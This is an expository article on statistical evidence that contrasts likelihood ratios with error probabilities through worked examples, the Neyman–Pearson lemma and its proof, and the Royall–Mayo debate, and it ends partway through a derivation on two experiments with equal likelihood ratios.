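# Likelihood ratios and error probabilities as measures of statistical evidence

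## What do a likelihood ratio and an error probability each tell us?

Statistical evidence is the support that data give to one hypothesis over another. Statisticians measure it in two main ways. A likelihood ratio compares how probable the observed result is under each of two hypotheses. An error probability is how often a method of drawing conclusions would go wrong over many uses, and computing it requires considering results that could have occurred but did not. Statisticians and philosophers have argued for decades over which of the two should be used to measure the strength of evidence. Likelihoodists favor the likelihood ratio alone, while error statisticians hold that the strength of evidence depends on the error probabilities of the method that produced it.

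A medical example, slightly adapted from a 1997 book by the likelihoodist statistician Richard Royall, shows how much the two measures can differ. Researchers believe an old treatment succeeds in about 20% of patients, and they hope a new one succeeds in 80%. They give the new treatment to 17 patients and see 9 successes. They test the hypothesis H0 that the new treatment's probability of success, θ, is 0.2 against the alternative H1 that θ is 0.8.

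If the patients respond independently, any particular sequence of 9 successes and 8 failures has probability θ⁹(1 − θ)⁸. Dividing its value under H1 by its value under H0 gives the likelihood ratio:

(0.8/0.2)⁹ × (0.2/0.8)⁸ = 4⁹/4⁸ = 4.

The data were four times as probable under H1 as under H0. The error probability is the chance of doing at least this well if the new treatment is no better than the old (θ = 0.2). The probability of 9 or more successes in 17 trials is then 0.0026.

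Royall called the likelihood ratio of 4 weak evidence. Mayo (2018), discussing his example in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence*, recounts that by convention a figure of 0.003 counts as very strong evidence against a success probability of 0.2. Both calculations are correct. The expected number of successes is 3.4 under H0 and 13.6 under H1, so the observed 9 is almost exactly halfway between them. The 0.003 is so small because H0 fits the data badly, and the ratio is only 4 because H1 fits nearly as badly. A success probability of 0.5, which neither hypothesis allows, makes the data 89 times as probable as H0 does and 22 times as probable as H1 does.

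### Hypotheses and their likelihoods

H0 and H1 are both simple hypotheses because each fixes the probability of every possible result, from 0 successes to 17. A composite hypothesis, such as "θ is greater than 0.2", leaves at least one parameter unspecified, so it does not determine a single probability for 9 successes in 17. That probability is about 0.19 if θ is 0.5 and about 0.0001 if θ is 0.9. The distinction between simple and composite hypotheses comes from Neyman and Pearson's *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933).

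Royall would not call the data strong evidence for "above 0.2" against "0.2 or below", because they support some values above 0.2 less than 0.2 itself. For example, they favour 0.2 over 0.9 by a factor of 22. Mayo answers that a researcher who rejects "0.2 or below" claims only that θ exceeds 0.2 by some amount, not that the data support every value above 0.2 more than every value below it. Royall's objection does not apply to the claim as she reads it, but it shows that the two sides mean different things by the same sentence about θ.

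The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data under that hypothesis, treated as a function of the hypothesis. For 9 successes in 17 patients, it is 0.0021 for H0 and 0.0084 for H1. According to Edwards (1997), in *What did Fisher mean by "inverse probability" in 1912–1922?*, the statistician R. A. Fisher first defined the word in 1921 to clarify what he had until then called inverse probability. Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, defined likelihood only up to a constant factor. The figures above include a factor of 24,310, the number of orders in which 9 successes can occur among 17 patients, but this factor cancels in the likelihood ratio, so it can be left out.

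The likelihood of a hypothesis H1 is the probability of the data if H1 is true, which can differ greatly from the probability of H1 given the data. Fisher insisted that likelihood was not "a synonym of probability", and he admitted that his own earlier argument had relied on confusing the two. Mayo gives the example of a stock-picking firm whose promotional letter lists only winners. Given that letter, the hypothesis that the firm's method always picks winners has a likelihood of 1, the highest possible. Readers still shouldn't think the hypothesis probable, especially before ruling out that the firm dropped the losers from the list afterwards.

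Likelihoods also need not add up to 1 over the possible hypotheses, and rescaling them to do so does not make them probabilities. The biostatistician Charles Rohde (2004), in *Statistics, Likelihood and Evidence*, shows why with a coin made by joining a penny to a nickel. He supposes that someone tosses an ordinary nickel 20 times to learn the joined coin's probability of heads, θ. The tosses are irrelevant to θ, so every value of θ has the same likelihood. Treated as a probability distribution, this flat curve gives probability 1/2 to "θ is at most 1/2". The likelihood is also flat for θ², the probability of two heads in a row, and treating that curve the same way gives probability 1/4 to "θ² is at most 1/4", which is the same claim. Likelihood ratios avoid this problem because the ratio between two values stays the same however one relabels them.

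What a likelihood ratio can do is change a probability that someone already has. Bayes' theorem, in its odds form, reads:

P(H1 | data) / P(H0 | data) = likelihood ratio × P(H1) / P(H0).

The last fraction is the prior odds, the odds before the data came in. Suppose someone thought H0 was ten times as probable as H1 before the trial, and thought these were the only two possibilities. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 4 changes the odds from 1 to 10 to 4 to 10, and the probability of H1 rises from 9% to 29%. Given the same data, someone who started at even odds would also multiply by 4 and end at 4 to 1, or 80%.

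### Tests and their errors

The sample space is the set of all results the experiment could have given. Here it runs from 0 to 17 successes. The middle of it looks like this:

| Successes | Probability under H0 (θ = 0.2) | Probability under H1 (θ = 0.8) | Likelihood ratio, H1 to H0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.068 | 0.00007 | 1/1,024 |
| 7 | 0.027 | 0.0004 | 1/64 |
| 8 | 0.0084 | 0.0021 | 1/4 |
| 9 | 0.0021 | 0.0084 | 4 |
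| 10 | 0.0004 | 0.027 | 64 |
| 11 | 0.00007 | 0.068 | 1,024 |

Each further success multiplies the ratio by 16, so 9 successes is the weakest result that favours H1. A likelihoodist uses only the table row for the observed result, whereas an error probability is the sum of a column over many rows.

A test is a rule that specifies, for every point of the sample space, whether to reject H0. The results that lead to rejection make up the critical region. For example, the rule "reject H0 on 9 or more successes" has a critical region from 9 to 17. Rejecting H0 when it is true is a Type I error, and its probability is the size of the test, written α. For this rule α is 0.0026. Failing to reject H0 when H1 is true is a Type II error, with probability β. Here β is the probability of 8 or fewer successes under H1, which is also 0.0026 because 0.2 and 0.8 are equally far from one half. The power of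 the test, 1 − β, is the probability of rejecting H0 when H1 is true, here 0.9974.

Moving the cut-off lowers the probability of one error and raises that of the other. Rejecting only on 10 or more successes lowers α to 0.0005 and raises β to 0.011. Neyman and Pearson compared the choice to a court's, which risks convicting an innocent man or acquitting a guilty one. They thought mathematics could show how to control and minimise the two risks, but the investigator had to decide which mattered more. Their paper also gives the method for finding the best critical region of a given size, now called the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

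The p-value is the probability, under H0, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. "Extreme" here means many successes, so the p-value for 9 successes is 0.0026. (The usual normal approximation is poor with so few patients. It puts the result about 3.4 standard errors above 20%, which would make the p-value too small by a factor of about eight.) The p-value equals the size of the test above only because the observed result is at the edge of the critical region. If a researcher had decided in advance to reject on 7 or more successes, the size of the test would be 0.038 whatever the result, but the p-value would still depend on the number of successes observed.

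The p-value is also not the probability that H0 is true. Someone who began at even odds between H0 and H1 gives H0 a probability of 20% after seeing the data, even though the p-value is 0.003. The two numbers measure different things, and only the probability of H0 depends on prior odds.

Neyman and Pearson, the founders of this theory, wrote that no test based on probability theory "can by itself provide any valuable evidence of the truth or falsehood" of a particular hypothesis. They offered a "rule of behaviour" that keeps a person who follows it from being wrong too often in the long run. Later error statisticians wanted to use error probabilities as evidence too.

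### The law of likelihood and the likelihood principle

The likelihoodist position is based on the law of likelihood, which the philosopher Ian Hacking formulated in 1965 and had given up by 1972. Under this law, data support H1 over H0 exactly when the likelihood ratio exceeds 1, and the size of the ratio measures the strength of that support. Few people would dispute the first claim for two simple hypotheses chosen in advance. The second is much bolder because it implies that nothing else affects the strength of the evidence.

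Rohde illustrates the scale with two urns, one containing only white balls and the other half white and half red. Someone draws balls from one urn without knowing which it is, and puts each ball back before drawing again. Every white ball doubles the likelihood ratio in favour of the all-white urn. Three in a row give a ratio of 8, which he calls moderately strong evidence, and five give 32, which he calls strong. The evidence from the 17 patients is as strong as that from two white balls in a row, which give a ratio of 4.

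The likelihood principle has a similar name but makes a separate claim. It says that two results carry the same evidence about θ whenever their likelihood functions are proportional, however the researchers collected the data. Suppose a second team planned to treat patients until the eighth failure, which came with patient 17. Their likelihood function is 11,440 × θ⁹(1 − θ)⁸, and the first team's is 24,310 × θ⁹(1 − θ)⁸. These differ only by a constant factor, so according to the principle the teams have the same evidence. Their sample spaces differ, though, because the second team could have ended with any number of patients from 8 upwards. Mayo (2014), in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, explains that error probabilities such as p-values and confidence levels depend on the distribution of results over the whole sample space, so methods that use them violate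 the principle.

The principle specifies when two bodies of data are equivalent as evidence, but not how strong either of them is. The law measures that strength for one pair of hypotheses at a time. Rohde derives the principle from the law. If two results have proportional likelihood functions, the likelihood ratio for any two values of θ is the same for both results, so by the law the evidence must be the same too. The law does not follow from the principle, and many Bayesians accept the principle but reject a ratio without prior probabilities as the whole measure of support. The statistician Allan Birnbaum gave a well-known and disputed argument for accepting the principle without first accepting the law.

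*The likelihood principle does not entail a ‘sure thing’, ‘evil demon’* (2015) points out that basic textbooks rarely include the likelihood principle, and that its wording and even its name vary from author to author. Some versions require people to draw the same conclusions, or even take the same actions, when likelihoods are proportional. Rohde rejects those versions because conclusions and actions depend on more than evidence.

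### Belief, action and evidence

That remark relies on Royall's distinction among three questions a person can ask after seeing data: what to believe, what to do, and how to interpret the observation as evidence for one hypothesis against another. Rohde illustrates them with a diagnostic test that is positive in 95% of people who have a disease and in 2% of people who do not. If a patient tests positive, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.02 = 47.5.

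The doctor's belief should depend on how common the disease is. If one patient in a hundred has it, a positive result raises the probability to only 32%. (The prior probability would have to be about 2% for the patient to be as likely sick as healthy.) The decision to treat should also depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If leaving a sick patient untreated is ten times as bad as treating a healthy one, the doctor should treat at 32%, even though the patient is probably healthy. The result is evidence for the disease, favouring it by a factor of 47.5, whatever the prevalence and however bad the mistakes.

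Royall assigned prior probabilities to the question of belief, error probabilities to the question of action, and only the law of likelihood to the question of evidence. This division settles much of the dispute by definition. Mayo objects that it has no place for what she most wants to know, which is how well the data have tested a claim. In her view, a method that would easily have produced an impressive result for a false hypothesis has tested that hypothesis poorly in the case at hand. She thinks this weakens the evidence itself, regardless of how the method would perform over a long run of future decisions.

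### What it means to calibrate evidence

Her worry raises the practical question of what makes a likelihood ratio of 4 weak and one of 22 moderately strong on Royall's scale. On her account, Neyman and Pearson answer this by looking at how probable a ratio that large would be under the various hypotheses. From here on, evidence is called calibrated if a reader can tell from its reported strength how often a report that strong would favour a false hypothesis, either exactly or as an upper limit.

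In the trial of 17 patients, a ratio of 4 or more in favour of H1 occurs exactly when there are 9 or more successes, which has probability 0.0026 under H0. This error probability is how often a ratio that large would occur if H0 were true. Drawing two white balls from the urn also gives a ratio of 4, but the half-white urn yields two white balls in a row a quarter of the time, so a ratio of at least 4 for the wrong urn occurs about a hundred times as often as it does in the medical trial. Someone told only that the likelihood ratio was 4 cannot tell which of these situations they are in. Whether the ratio even sets an upper limit on the error probability depends on how the researcher chose the two hypotheses. A p-value from a test carried out as planned is calibrated against H0 by construction, since under H0 a p-value of 0.003 or less occurs at most 3 times in 1,000, but it does not measure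 how well H1 fits the data.

Calibration has another, more common meaning for probability forecasts. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she announced a 70% chance of rain. This kind of calibration concerns how often announcements come true, whereas calibrated evidence concerns how often the data would seem to favour a false hypothesis. The two rates can differ greatly. In the diagnostic test, 2% of people without the disease test positive in any population, but the share of people testing positive who have the disease is 32% when one person in a hundred is ill and 98% when half are.

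## How does the Neyman-Pearson lemma turn a likelihood ratio into a test?

Any set of results that is improbable enough under H0 can serve as a critical region. In the trial of 17 patients, a researcher who wants a size of at most 0.05 could reject H0 on 7 or more successes, which has probability 0.038 if θ is 0.2. She could also reject H0 when no patient recovers, which has probability 0.023. This second region would be absurd if the alternative is a success rate of 80%, but the size of the test does not show that. Neyman and Pearson wanted a principle for choosing among such regions, and they used the likelihood ratio for five years before they could prove why it worked.

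### From intuition to theorem

The idea of bringing alternatives into a test came from W. S. Gosset, who published as "Student". Bartlett, in *Neyman and the Theory of Statistical Inference*, traces it to a letter Gosset wrote to Egon Pearson on 11 May 1926. Fisher, by contrast, tended to discuss tests in terms of H0 alone. Pearson had begun to doubt that the tests then in use had any justification, and he wrote to Jerzy Neyman for help. On Bartlett's account, Pearson raised the problems and Neyman gave them a mathematical form and solved them.

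Neyman and Pearson (1928), in *On the Use and Interpretation of Certain Test Criteria*, used eight measurements to show why a test needs more than H0. The measurements all lay between −1.1 and 1.0, and H0 was that they came from a normal population with mean 0 and standard deviation 100. If the criterion is distance from the centre of that population, the p-value is close to 1, because the sample is almost exactly at the centre. But hardly anyone would still believe that the standard deviation was 100, because a standard deviation of 0.5 makes the data about 8 × 10¹⁵ times as probable. Neyman and Pearson held that a sample's rarity under H0 would not justify rejecting H0 "if there were no other more probable hypotheses conceivable".

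Neyman and Pearson proposed drawing the boundary of the critical region along a line of constant likelihood ratio. Their argument was intuitive, and they did not claim that the method was the best one. They also saw that a researcher cannot estimate the Type I error from the ratio alone and needs its distribution under H0, so they computed tables of that distribution for sample sizes from 3 to 50.

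By 1933 Neyman and Pearson were calling their criterion "a tool not fully understood". It had reproduced many tests that statisticians already used, and nobody knew why. They now asked a more precise question: among all critical regions with the same probability under H0, which has the highest probability under H1? Choosing that region fixes the rate of Type I errors and makes Type II errors as rare as possible. *Neyman-Pearson Tests* (Mayo, 2024) recounts that Egon Pearson's father, Karl, presented their paper to the Royal Society although he was hostile to it, and that Fisher, later a severe critic of the theory, recommended it as a referee.

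### The lemma and its proof

Let p0(x) and p1(x) be the probabilities of a result x under H0 and H1, both simple hypotheses. A test φ assigns each result x a number φ(x) from 0 to 1, the probability of rejecting H0 if x occurs. An ordinary test has φ(x) = 1 inside the critical region and φ(x) = 0 outside it. If φ(x) is strictly between 0 and 1, the researcher uses a random draw to decide whether to reject H0. The size of the test is the sum of φ(x)p0(x) over the sample space, and its power is the sum of φ(x)p1(x). For continuous data, integrals replace the sums.

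**Neyman–Pearson lemma.** For any α between 0 and 1 there are a cut-off k and a probability γ for which the test

φ\*(x) = 1 if p1(x) > k·p0(x)
φ\*(x) = γ if p1(x) = k·p0(x)
φ\*(x) = 0 if p1(x) < k·p0(x)

has size exactly α. No test of size α or less has more power than φ\*.

To find k, start with a very high cut-off and lower it. The probability under H0 of a ratio above the cut-off climbs from 0, sometimes in jumps. Stop where it reaches α or jumps past it. If it jumps past α at k, then rejecting only above k gives a size that is too small, and rejecting at k as well gives one that is too large. The right share of the boundary is

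γ = [α − P0(ratio > k)] / P0(ratio = k).

Now let φ be any rival test of size α or less. For each result x, consider the product

(φ\*(x) − φ(x)) × (p1(x) − k·p0(x)).

It is never negative. Where p1 is greater than k·p0, φ\* is 1 and φ cannot exceed it, so neither factor is negative. Where p1 is less than k·p0, φ\* is 0 and φ cannot be below it, so neither factor is positive, and their product is again at least 0. Where the two are equal, the product is 0. The sum of these products over all results is therefore at least 0, and rearranging it gives

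power of φ\* − power of φ ≥ k × (size of φ\* − size of φ).

The size of φ\* is α and the size of φ is at most α, so the right-hand side is at least 0. Therefore φ\* has at least as much power as φ, which completes the proof.

In their Stanford lecture notes *STATS 300A*, Mackey, Zhang and Wang (2015) give this version and also prove a converse. Any other most powerful test of the same size must reject wherever the ratio is above some cut-off and must not reject wherever it is below, so it can differ only where the ratio equals the cut-off. A test based on a statistic that ranks the results differently from the likelihood ratio will usually lose power.

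The original proof took another route. Neyman and Pearson assumed continuous probability densities and did not use random draws. They first showed, by the calculus of variations, that the ratio must be constant along the boundary of the best region. Then they compared that region with a rival of the same size. Take away the part that the two regions share, and what remains of each has the same probability under H0. But the remainder of the best region consists of points where the ratio is above the cut-off, and the remainder of the rival consists of points where it is below. The best region must then have the higher probability under H1. (They wrote the ratio with H0 on top, so their tests reject on small values.)

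### Type I error as a budget

When a researcher adds a result x to the critical region, the probability of a Type I error rises by p0(x) and the power rises by p1(x). The probability of a Type I error can't exceed α, so she does best by starting with the results that have the highest likelihood ratio, p1(x)/p0(x), because they add the most power per unit of error.

In the trial, adding 7 successes to the rejection region raises the size by 0.027 and the power by 0.0004. Adding 0 successes raises the size by almost as much, 0.023, but raises the power by only about one trillionth. A researcher who ranked results by their rarity under H0 would still add 0 before 7, because 0 is rarer. Her test would reject on 0 and on 8 or more, with a size of 0.033 and a β of 0.00049. Rejecting on 7 or more has a size of 0.038 and a β of 0.000076, less than a sixth of hers.

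Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1973), in *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation*, showed that the analogy with a budget is exact. In their example, a public agency has 70 units of money and five possible projects, which return 4, 2.5, 2, 1 and 0.75 units of benefit per unit spent. The agency fully funds the best two, at a cost of 50, and spends the remaining 20 on two thirds of the next. The part-funded project corresponds to the random draw at the boundary of a test. The cut-off k corresponds to what economists call a shadow price, which here is the rate at which power rises as the allowed Type I error increases.

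The same reasoning explains why the lemma uses the ratio p1/p0 rather than the difference p1 − p0. *The Shadow Price of Power* (Shalizi, 2009) explains the choice in economic terms. The rejection region grows until the power gained from the next point, p1, only just equals k times the probability of false rejection it adds, p0. A rule based on differences can go badly wrong. Suppose a researcher rejects H0 whenever p1 exceeds p0 by more than 0.024. In the trial she would reject on 10 to 16 successes but not on 17. Seventeen successes out of 17 are somewhat improbable even under H1 (0.0225), so the difference is too small for her to reject. But that outcome is practically impossible under H0, so including it in the region would add almost nothing to the probability of a false rejection.

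*A Partial-Matching Proof of the Neyman–Pearson Lemma* (Tabri, 2026) arrives at the likelihood ratio without proposing it in advance, by removing the probability that the two distributions share. Its example has three possible results, a, b and c, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under H0 and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 under H1. The shared part is 0.2 at a, 0.3 at b and 0.2 at c. What is left of H1 is all at c, so the researcher should reject H0 there. What is left of H0 is all at a, so she should not reject it there. Nothing is left at b, so she may either reject or not. If she decides by tossing a fair coin at b, her test has size 0.35 and power 0.65, and no test of that size has greater power.

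The shared part, 0.7 in this example, is also the smallest possible value of α + β. For the 17 patients, the two distributions share only 0.0052, and the rule "reject on 9 or more" achieves that minimum. To weight the two errors unequally, Tabri multiplies the H0 distribution by k before matching.

### Choosing a cut-off for the 17 patients

For s successes in 17 trials, the likelihood ratio is 4ˢ × (1/4)¹⁷⁻ˢ = 4²ˢ⁻¹⁷. This ratio rises with s, so the most powerful tests all reject when the number of successes is large enough, and they differ only in the cutoff.

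| Reject H0 on | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 0.106 | 0.000009 |
| 7 or more, and on 6 with probability 0.18 | 0.050 | 0.000064 |
| 7 or more | 0.038 | 0.000076 |
| 8 or more | 0.011 | 0.00049 |
| 9 or more | 0.0026 | 0.0026 |

No whole number of successes gives a size of exactly 0.05. The lemma fills the gap by putting k at the ratio for 6 successes, 4⁻⁵ = 1/1,024, and setting

γ = (0.0500 − 0.0377) / 0.0680 = 0.18.

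A researcher who sees exactly 6 successes then rejects H0 with probability 0.18. She misses an effective treatment if 5 or fewer patients recover, or if 6 recover and the random draw does not reject H0. Under H1, the probability of this error is β = 0.0000092 + 0.82 × 0.0000664 = 0.000064.

In a trial run this way, two teams with identical data could reach opposite conclusions because of a random draw unrelated to the treatment. According to *Hypothesis Testing*, lecture notes from Simon Fraser University, nobody uses the procedure, and statisticians instead choose a size they can achieve without the draw, such as 0.038.

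The random draw does have a theoretical purpose, because without it the most powerful test can be ridiculous. *Hypothesis Testing* gives an example with five trials, a success probability of 1/2 under H0 and 3/4 under H1, and a permitted size of 1/16. Under H0, 5 successes have probability 1/32, so rejecting on that result leaves 1/32 of the permitted size. Also rejecting on 4 successes, which have probability 5/32, would exceed the permitted size, but rejecting on 0 successes uses exactly the remaining 1/32. The most powerful test without a random draw therefore rejects 1/2 in favour of 3/4 when every trial fails. The same problem arises with the 17 patients if the permitted size is 0.061, because a test that rejects on 7 or more successes has room to add only the result of 0 successes.

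Choosing which data sets should lead a test to reject the null hypothesis is a knapsack problem, in which the goal is to pack a bag with the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, without splitting any item. Statisticians still build tests this way. The 2025 paper *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests* applies the method to comparisons of two success rates. Each possible data set's value is its contribution to power, and its weight is its contribution to Type I error.

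### What the ratio does and what the sampling distribution does

Results enter the critical region in order of their likelihood ratio, and the point where the region stops depends on how probable the results are under H0. The cut-off k therefore has no fixed meaning as a strength of evidence. With 17 patients, the test of size 0.05 has its cut-off at a ratio of 1/1,024. Critics object to this because the test rejects H0 on some results that strongly favour H0. With only 5 patients and the same two hypotheses, the ratio for s successes is 4²ˢ⁻⁵, and the cut-off is at 3 successes, where the ratio is 4.

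The logarithm of the ratio, or the number of successes, would produce the same tests, because only the order of the outcomes matters. A likelihoodist therefore cannot use the lemma to show how much stronger the evidence is at a ratio of 64 than at a ratio of 4. Nor can an error statistician use it to show that α measures evidence, because the proof treats α as a chosen constraint.

In a 1947 passage that Mayo reprints, Egon Pearson described building a test in three steps. The statistician first lists the possible results, then orders them with a series of boundaries so that crossing each one makes her more inclined to prefer the alternatives to H0, and only then attaches to each boundary its probability under H0. The 1933 mathematics starts from a chosen error rate, but Pearson insisted that the ordering had to come first in the reasoning, because an error rate is no use until the statistician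 has decided which results count as further from H0.

Neyman and Pearson left the choice of α to the investigator, and the usual 0.05 is mostly a historical habit. Instead of fixing α, the investigator can minimise a weighted sum, kα + β, where k is the weight given to Type I errors. The cut-off for the likelihood ratio is then k, or 1 if both types of error are weighted equally. Fowlie (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson lemma for Bayes factors*, points out that a region that minimises such a sum is also the most powerful region of its size, so fixing α and minimising a weighted sum lead to the same family of tests.

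A conventional α implies a weighting of the two types of error. On Weinstein and Zeckhauser's analysis, the right k is the prior odds in favour of H0 multiplied by how much worse a Type I error is than a Type II error. If the prior odds are even, the 5% test on 17 patients suits someone who thinks missing an effective treatment is 1,024 times as bad as adopting a useless one, while the 5% test on 5 patients suits someone who thinks adopting a useless treatment is 4 times as bad as missing an effective one. It's hard to believe that a researcher who uses 5% in both trials has changed her mind that much about the patients' interests. A better reason to keep α constant would be to have the same guarantee against false alarms in every study, however much power she loses.

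### Composite hypotheses

So far H1 has named a single success rate. Researchers are seldom in that position, and would more often test θ = 0.2 against every value above 0.2. The lemma extends to this case. For any particular value θ1 above 0.2, the likelihood ratio is

(θ1/0.2)ˢ × ((1 − θ1)/0.8)¹⁷⁻ˢ,

and it rises with s. The results therefore come in the same order whichever θ1 is true, and the probabilities that determine the cut-off are those at θ = 0.2, which do not involve θ1 at all. So "reject on 7 or more" is the most powerful test of its size against 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 alike. Statisticians call such a test uniformly most powerful. It is not equally powerful everywhere: its power is 0.22 at θ = 0.3, 0.83 at 0.5 and above 0.999 at 0.8. But no test of size 0.038 or less does better at any of them.

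H0 can be composite too, such as "θ is 0.2 or less". The test then keeps its size only if it rejects no more often at values of θ below 0.2 than at 0.2, and the lemma guarantees this. If H0 is the lower of any two success rates and H1 is the higher, the test is the most powerful of its size for that pair. At the higher rate, it therefore rejects at least as often as a rule that ignores the data and rejects at random with probability equal to that size. The random rule rejects equally often at both rates, so the test must reject at least as often at the higher rate as at the lower. For example, it rejects with probability 0.0008 at θ = 0.1 and 0.038 at θ = 0.2.

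Karlin and Rubin (1956) worked out the general theory in *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio*. It applies when a single number summarises the data and the likelihood ratio of any higher parameter value to any lower one never falls as that number grows. Binomial and Poisson counts meet this condition, as do normal measurements with a known standard deviation. Mackey and colleagues give a counterexample, the Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but has very heavy tails. An enormous observation is almost equally probable whether the centre is at 0 or at some higher point, so the ratio falls back towards 1, and moderate observations can be better evidence for the higher centre than enormous ones.

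A two-sided alternative usually rules out a uniformly most powerful test, even for binomial data. Suppose the new treatment could be better or worse than the old one. The best test against θ = 0.5 rejects the null hypothesis when there are many successes, while the best test against θ = 0.1 rejects it when there are few. The table compares four tests, each randomized at its boundaries to have size 0.05.

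| Test of θ = 0.2 | Power if θ = 0.1 | Power if θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects on many successes | 0.0015 | 0.85 |
| Rejects on few successes | 0.26 | 0.00004 |
| Spends 0.025 on each end | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Has the best average power at 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.78 |

A uniformly most powerful test would need 0.26 in one column and 0.85 in the other. That would take the whole budget twice.

One remedy is to consider only unbiased tests, whose power never drops below their size. This excludes the test that rejects only on many successes, since at θ = 0.1 it rejects with probability 0.0015, much less often than when H0 is true. For the mean of a normal population with known standard deviation, *Hypothesis Testing* proves that the most powerful unbiased test is the usual two-sided one, which rejects when the sample mean is far from its H0 value in either direction. A researcher who cares far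 more about harm than about benefit might not accept unbiasedness as a requirement.

Fowlie recommends averaging over the possible values of θ under H1. If the researcher gives weights to these values, the weighted average of their distributions is a simple hypothesis, so the lemma applies to it directly. The resulting ratio is a Bayes factor, a likelihood ratio in which each side is averaged over any unknown parameters. With equal weights on 0.1 and 0.5, as in the last row of the table, the test rejects H0 on 0 successes, on 8 or more, and 62% of the time on 7. Its size is an ordinary Type I error rate because H0 is still simple, but the test is optimal only on average and only for the chosen weights.

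Neyman and Pearson were wary of putting such weights into a test. Where no single region was best against every alternative, they went back to their 1928 criterion, which compares H0 with the alternative that fits the data best. They showed that the resulting region fits together with the best regions for the separate alternatives, and it looked sensible, but they left open whether it was the best choice.

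### "Rules to govern our behaviour"

The lemma is about how often a test gives the wrong answer. The 1933 paper begins with a separate question, which is what that frequency means for a single experiment. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand had discussed whether a close group of stars was a real system or a chance alignment. The usual method was to calculate how improbable such closeness would be by chance, and Bertrand doubted that this could ever give a reliable answer. Émile Borel, also a French mathematician, thought it could if the statistician chose a feature of the data that was in some way remarkable.

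Neyman and Pearson agreed with both Bertrand and Borel, because they thought the two men were answering different questions. Bertrand was right about whether these particular stars form a system. The exact angle between two stars has probability zero whatever it is, so improbability under chance cannot by itself be evidence of another cause. Borel was right that there are good "rules to govern our behaviour" towards hypotheses, such as rejecting a hypothesis whenever some number calculated from the data exceeds a limit. Such a rule "tells us nothing as to whether in a particular case" the hypothesis is true, but it limits how often someone using it rejects true hypotheses, and she may also be able to show that she will reject false ones often enough.

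Read literally, Neyman and Pearson's 1933 paper implies that the small size of the rule "reject on 9 or more successes" is not evidence about the particular treatment that produced 9 successes in 17 patients. This reading fits very well with Royall's view that error probabilities bear on the question of what to do.

Mayo (2017), in *Jerzy Neyman and “Les Miserables Citations”*, rejects the literal reading of the passage. Mayo argues that people quote it without the dispute that prompted it, and that Neyman and Pearson were still working out their basic concepts and had not yet coined the word "power". Mayo also cites Pearson's 1955 reply to Fisher, in which Pearson wrote that he and Neyman had shared Fisher's view of a test as "a means of learning" from the start. Pearson added that they noticed the parallel with acceptance sampling, in which a factory accepts or rejects batches of goods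 by rule, only after the main lines of the theory were in place.

Pearson was writing more than twenty years later, in answer to a hostile critic, so his recollection is weaker evidence than the early papers, but those papers give him some support. In 1928 Neyman and Pearson described tests as tools that "give no final verdict" but help the investigator to form one. Even the 1933 paper allows for rejecting a hypothesis "with varying degrees of confidence", or for remaining in doubt, and degrees of confidence would play no part in a pure rule of behaviour. Neyman's later work points the other way. Bartlett reports that Neyman defended his theory of confidence intervals purely by its long-run behaviour. The joint papers probably contain both attitudes because the two men did not fully share one. Lehmann (1993), in *The Fisher, Neyman-Pearson Theories of Testing Hypotheses*, argued that the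 philosophical differences with Fisher were also real, but that Fisher's theory and the Neyman-Pearson theory complement each other in their main practical aspects.

Bartlett thought long-run behaviour a poor defence of an inference that is plainly wrong in the particular case. An engine driver who sees an obstruction on the line brakes, and does not reason that ignoring obstructions would be correct on most journeys. Bartlett also reports Hacking's distinction between judging a test before the trial and judging it afterwards. Before the 17 patients receive the treatment, size and power give a researcher what she needs to compare plans. Once 9 of them have recovered, she knows the exact result, not just that it falls in the critical region, and the lemma gives no rule for using that extra information.

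## Why do error probabilities depend on results that did not occur?

The likelihood ratio for 9 successes in 17 uses only the probabilities of that one result. The error probabilities of the rule that rejects H0 on 9 or more successes draw on every result from 0 to 17:

α = P0(9) + P0(10) + … + P0(17) = 0.0026
β = P1(0) + P1(1) + … + P1(8) = 0.0026.

Eight of the nine terms in α and all nine terms in β are probabilities of results that the researchers did not see. The researchers could have calculated both sums before treating anyone, and both would have been the same if all 17 patients had recovered.

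An error probability is therefore a property of a procedure. A Type I error rate belongs to a rule for responding to each possible number of successes, not to the nine successes observed. The p-value changes with the data because the observed result determines where the region starts, but it is still the probability of the whole region, here 9 to 17 successes.

### Two experiments with the same likelihood ratios

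In *The Likelihood Principle*, Berger and Wolpert (1988) compare two experiments, A and B, that each have three possible results.

| Result | A, under H0 | A, under H1 | B, under H0 | B, under H1 | Likelihood ratio in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.026 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.055 | 0.73 | 0.803 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.855 | 0.01 | 0.171 | 17.1 |

Each result has the same likelihood ratio in A as in B, so by the law of likelihood it is equally strong evidence in both. A test that rejects H0 whenever the ratio exceeds 1 rejects on result 2 or 3. In A it has α = 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 and β = 0.09. In B it has α = 0.73 + 0.01 = 0.74 and β = 0.026. The test is fairly good in A but very poor in B, because it rejects H0 on result 2, which is rare in A but is the usual result in B whichever hypothesis is true.

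Result 3 has a likelihood ratio of 17.1 in both experiments. If H0 is true, it occurs in 5% of runs of A and 1% of runs of B, so it misleads five times as often in A. Judged by its p-value, result 3 is stronger evidence against H0 in B. Yet most people would rather run A, because if H1 is true, A produces result 3 in 85.5% of runs and B in only 17.1%. An error statistician who wants to grade the evidence has to decide which of these frequencies matter and how much. A likelihoodist can agree that A is the better experiment to plan, but hold that someone who ran B and got result 3 was lucky and has evidence as good as the same result from A.

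Equal ratios allow such different error rates because they do not determine the probabilities. Let c be the probability of result 3 under H0. The probabilities under each hypothesis must add up to 1, which forces result 2 to have probability 0.9 − 17c under H0 and result 1 to have probability 0.1 + 16c. The test that rejects on 2 or 3 then has

α = 0.9 − 16c and β = 0.01 + 1.6c.

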